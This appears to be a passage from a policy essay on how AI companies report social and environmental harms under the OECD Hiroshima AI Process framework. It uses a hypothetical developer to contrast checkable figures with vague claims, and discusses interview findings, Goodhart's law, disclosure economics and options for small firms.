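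This is a good disclosure of a fairly modest programme. The difference of 6 percentage points means about 120 more people were in work (6% of 2,000). The places cost $8 million, or about $67,000 for each of those 120. With 2,000 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from 3 to 9 points, so the improvement on last year's 4 points may be chance. A sceptical reader can make these calculations because Torvane published the numbers behind its claim.

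The model answer is about half as long as the one Microsoft gave in 2025 and would fit in the space for examples in version 2.0 of the questionnaire. In its next analysis, the OECD will use reports it receives by 15 January 2027.

Torvane could also have described the same year like this:

> Torvane AI is committed to a future in which everyone benefits from AI. We have invested more than $60 million in skills and sustainability, reached over 500,000 learners and made our models 20% more efficient. We work with leading academics, and independent experts have reviewed our figures.

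Each of these statements could be defended as true:

| Vague wording | What might be behind it | Test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "everyone benefits from AI" | No particular harm | Relevance |
| "more than $60 million" | $26 million of cash from two years, next year's $15 million budget and $20 million of free software | Scale |
| "over 500,000 learners" | Mostly visitors to a free web page | Result and additionality |
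| "20% more efficient" | Less energy per task, but 30% more electricity in total | Result |
| "independent experts have reviewed our figures" | A review that left out the 20% | Checkability |
| No figures for earlier years | A missed electricity target | Continuity |

Unfortunately, the vague answer makes Torvane look better. A journalist in a hurry would compare $60 million with $12 million, or 500,000 learners with 120 extra people in work. A company has little reason to write the first answer unless somebody gives it credit.

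### The Tokyo interviews and the objections to ranking

Grades could provide that credit, but companies that report to the OECD have already objected to them. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Seven were Japanese, including NTT and SoftBank, and the other four were Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report. They spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, usually for 30 to 45 minutes.

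Many of the organisations found the intent of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give. They also wrote for different readers. Some wanted to influence regulators or reassure business customers, while others wrote for the public or valued how the work brought their own departments together. Ema and colleagues recommend that each organisation state its main audience at the start of its report.

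In June 2025, most of the interviewees met officials and academics at the University of Tokyo. The researchers presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part. They want readers to treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and to consider differences between industries and cultures. They accept that someone should verify the information, but suggest that other schemes handle external audits.

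They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. For example, in the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that some doctors and hospitals had responded by avoiding sicker patients. A developer graded on the share of its trainees who find work could similarly recruit people who would have found work anyway.

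This is a good argument against a single score, and the six tests are open to the same abuse. A company could pass all of them with one small, easily measured project while ignoring a much larger harm, so adding up the results in the comparison table would be a mistake.

The companies' other objections deserve less weight. Those who opposed the ranking would have been subject to it. The interviewees' companies had all chosen to report, so we can't tell from the study whether grades would keep others away. The interviewees also had mixed views. One thought the framework needed some consistency to remain credible, and another expected recognition from shareholders and institutional investors to be a strong motive to take part. Investors would need a way to compare reports to reward the better ones.

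Outsiders will grade companies whether or not the OECD approves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives percentage scores to the documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks. Microsoft received 90% on governance and Google DeepMind received 10%. The OECD can still influence how fair such grades are, because graders depend on what it asks companies to publish.

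### The Brookings recommendations

Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies for more. They drew on the reports from the first round, interviews, and 110 responses to their survey. They circulated the survey through professional networks, so the respondents weren't a representative sample.

Three recommendations from Bogen and colleagues apply directly to 6d. The OECD could add quantitative measures so that readers can compare organisations. It could also set minimum expectations for questions that tend to get vague answers. Companies could state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditor found. Bogen and colleagues also want companies to separate what they have done from what they plan to do, and to answer on the form instead of relying on links.

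Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the report's authors has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. Despite these potential conflicts of interest, the report's recommendations are more demanding of the companies than the OECD is. Version 2.0 of the form, which came out four months later, has the mix of structured and open questions that Bogen and colleagues proposed, but the part that replaced 6d sets no minimum content and has no question about audits.

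Their detailed examples of good reporting concern risk assessment, such as whether a safety team is independent of product teams. A comparable minimum for 6d could be quite short:

- the harm that the project is meant to reduce
- the cash spent during the year, separate from pledges and donated products
- the result, and what the company compared it with
- the name of any outside checker, and which figures they checked
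- last year's value for the same measure

"None" and "not measured" should be acceptable answers to the last four. Readers learn something useful when a company has to write "not measured" beside a $10 million programme, and the company may want to give a better answer the following year.

### Why a company might stay silent

In theory, companies should publish even mediocre figures voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning separately in 1981. Suppose five developers spent $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million on reducing harm, and readers know these amounts but not which company spent which. If all five stay silent, readers assume that each spent the average, $30 million, so the top two can improve their reputations by publishing. Once they do, the average for the other three is $20 million, and the company that spent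 $30 million publishes as well. That leaves an average of $15 million, so the $20 million company publishes too. Only the company that spent least stays silent, and readers can infer that it spent $10 million.

Economists call this unravelling. It happens only when publishing costs nothing, readers believe the figures, and readers know the company has them. None of these conditions fully holds for question 6d.

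Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how the cost of publishing can stop the process. Suppose publishing costs each developer the equivalent of $8 million in staff time, legal risk and information that helps its rivals. The top three still publish. The $20 million company stays silent, along with the $10 million company, because publishing would raise readers' estimate of its spending by only $5 million, from $15 million to $20 million.

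The OECD's rules, under which it may remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its report, add to the risk of being specific. If Torvane cancelled its 2027 courses, a critic could point to the $15 million it had planned to spend, but nobody could show that it had broken its commitment to "a future in which everyone benefits from AI".

The third condition matters most for results. Ronald Dye argued in 1985 that a company can safely hide bad news if outsiders don't know whether it has any. Most developers have probably never tested whether their training helps people find work, so a company that ran a trial and found no effect could say nothing, and readers would assume it had never run one. The OECD could prevent this silence by asking whether the company has evaluated the project and where readers can find the results. A company with an unwelcome study would then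 have to publish it, admit withholding it, or give a false answer.

Companies seem to be selective about which AI risks they mention. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, though experts ranked it among the most severe risks and it is one of the socio-economic harms that 6d covers.

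The study suggests that companies left to choose which subjects they report on will tend to choose familiar ones. The omissions don't prove that any company was hiding something, since it may not have recognised the risk or may be managing it privately. Several leading developers are also missing from the sample because they weren't listed on a stock exchange at the time.

### What stricter demands would change

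The best evidence for stricter rules comes from climate reporting. Research cited by Saeri and colleagues found that after Britain required listed companies to include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. AI developers' own claims lack such a comparison group.

It may not apply to 6d. British companies had to report, but AI developers can choose not to answer the OECD's questions. Social programmes also have no standard unit of measurement, so if the OECD asked only for the number of people trained, companies would probably offer more short courses.

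Business groups would resist mandatory reporting. Business at OECD, which represents employers, supported reporting "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025). Some companies see a commercial reason to take part anyway. *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a post on the OECD's AI site, attributes this view to Salesforce. That advantage depends on customers being able to tell a good report from a poor one, which is a reason to ask more precise questions.

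The fear that stricter questions would drive companies away is reasonable but probably exaggerated, because lenient questions evidently aren't enough to bring in the missing developers. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the first questionnaire completed it, although it had no minimum content. Meta and xAI also stayed away from the simpler second version.

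A more precise question can also be easier to answer. Some of the people Bogen and colleagues consulted thought the open format discouraged companies because staff had to spend time deciding what to include and how to measure it. Five short fields could take less time to fill in than a blank box. But Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail may discourage participation, especially among smaller companies, so the list would have to stay short.

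Nobody has tested how many companies such a list would deter from reporting. The OECD could find out by giving the extra fields to a random half of respondents, then comparing how many in each half finish the form and what they write. With 35 reports in the second round so far, a single year's trial would detect only a very large difference, but it would still show which fields companies leave blank.

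Governments that want companies to stay can also reward good reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers consider reports when they buy AI systems or fund projects. For example, a ministry choosing between two chatbots might give some weight to whether each developer had published last year's figures.

### Smaller firms with little to report

Of the 24 organisations in the Brookings study, three had fewer than ten employees and three had between 50 and 249. It would be unreasonable to ask small firms for randomised trials, because they seldom have a research budget, and Bogen and colleagues found that those in narrow markets often know little about the systems their suppliers run.

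A small firm can still give a useful answer. For example, an eight-person firm that sells appointment software to vets and uses a large developer's model could write that it has no research budget, that it switched to the smallest model that passes its tests, and that its supplier refused to disclose how much energy each request uses. That answer is honest, takes ten minutes to write and identifies missing information that the supplier could provide. If hundreds of small firms reported the same refusal, the OECD would have good evidence that customers want the figure.

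The OECD simplified the form with small firms in mind, but OpenAI and Microsoft received the same simplified question as the vets' supplier. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD wouldn't have to lower its expectations of the rest. Small firms can also use the *HAIP Handbook* (2025), a guide with a worksheet, written by the three researchers who ran the Tokyo interviews.

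The OECD could keep one form and show the extra fields only to large developers. Organisations completing version 2.0 must already state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems. Reporting their size is optional, and size is measured by number of employees. Headcount is a poor guide to environmental harm, because a laboratory with 200 staff can use more electricity than a bank with 50,000. Annual spending on computing power would be a better threshold, and even a developer that rents all its data centres can get that figure from its bills.
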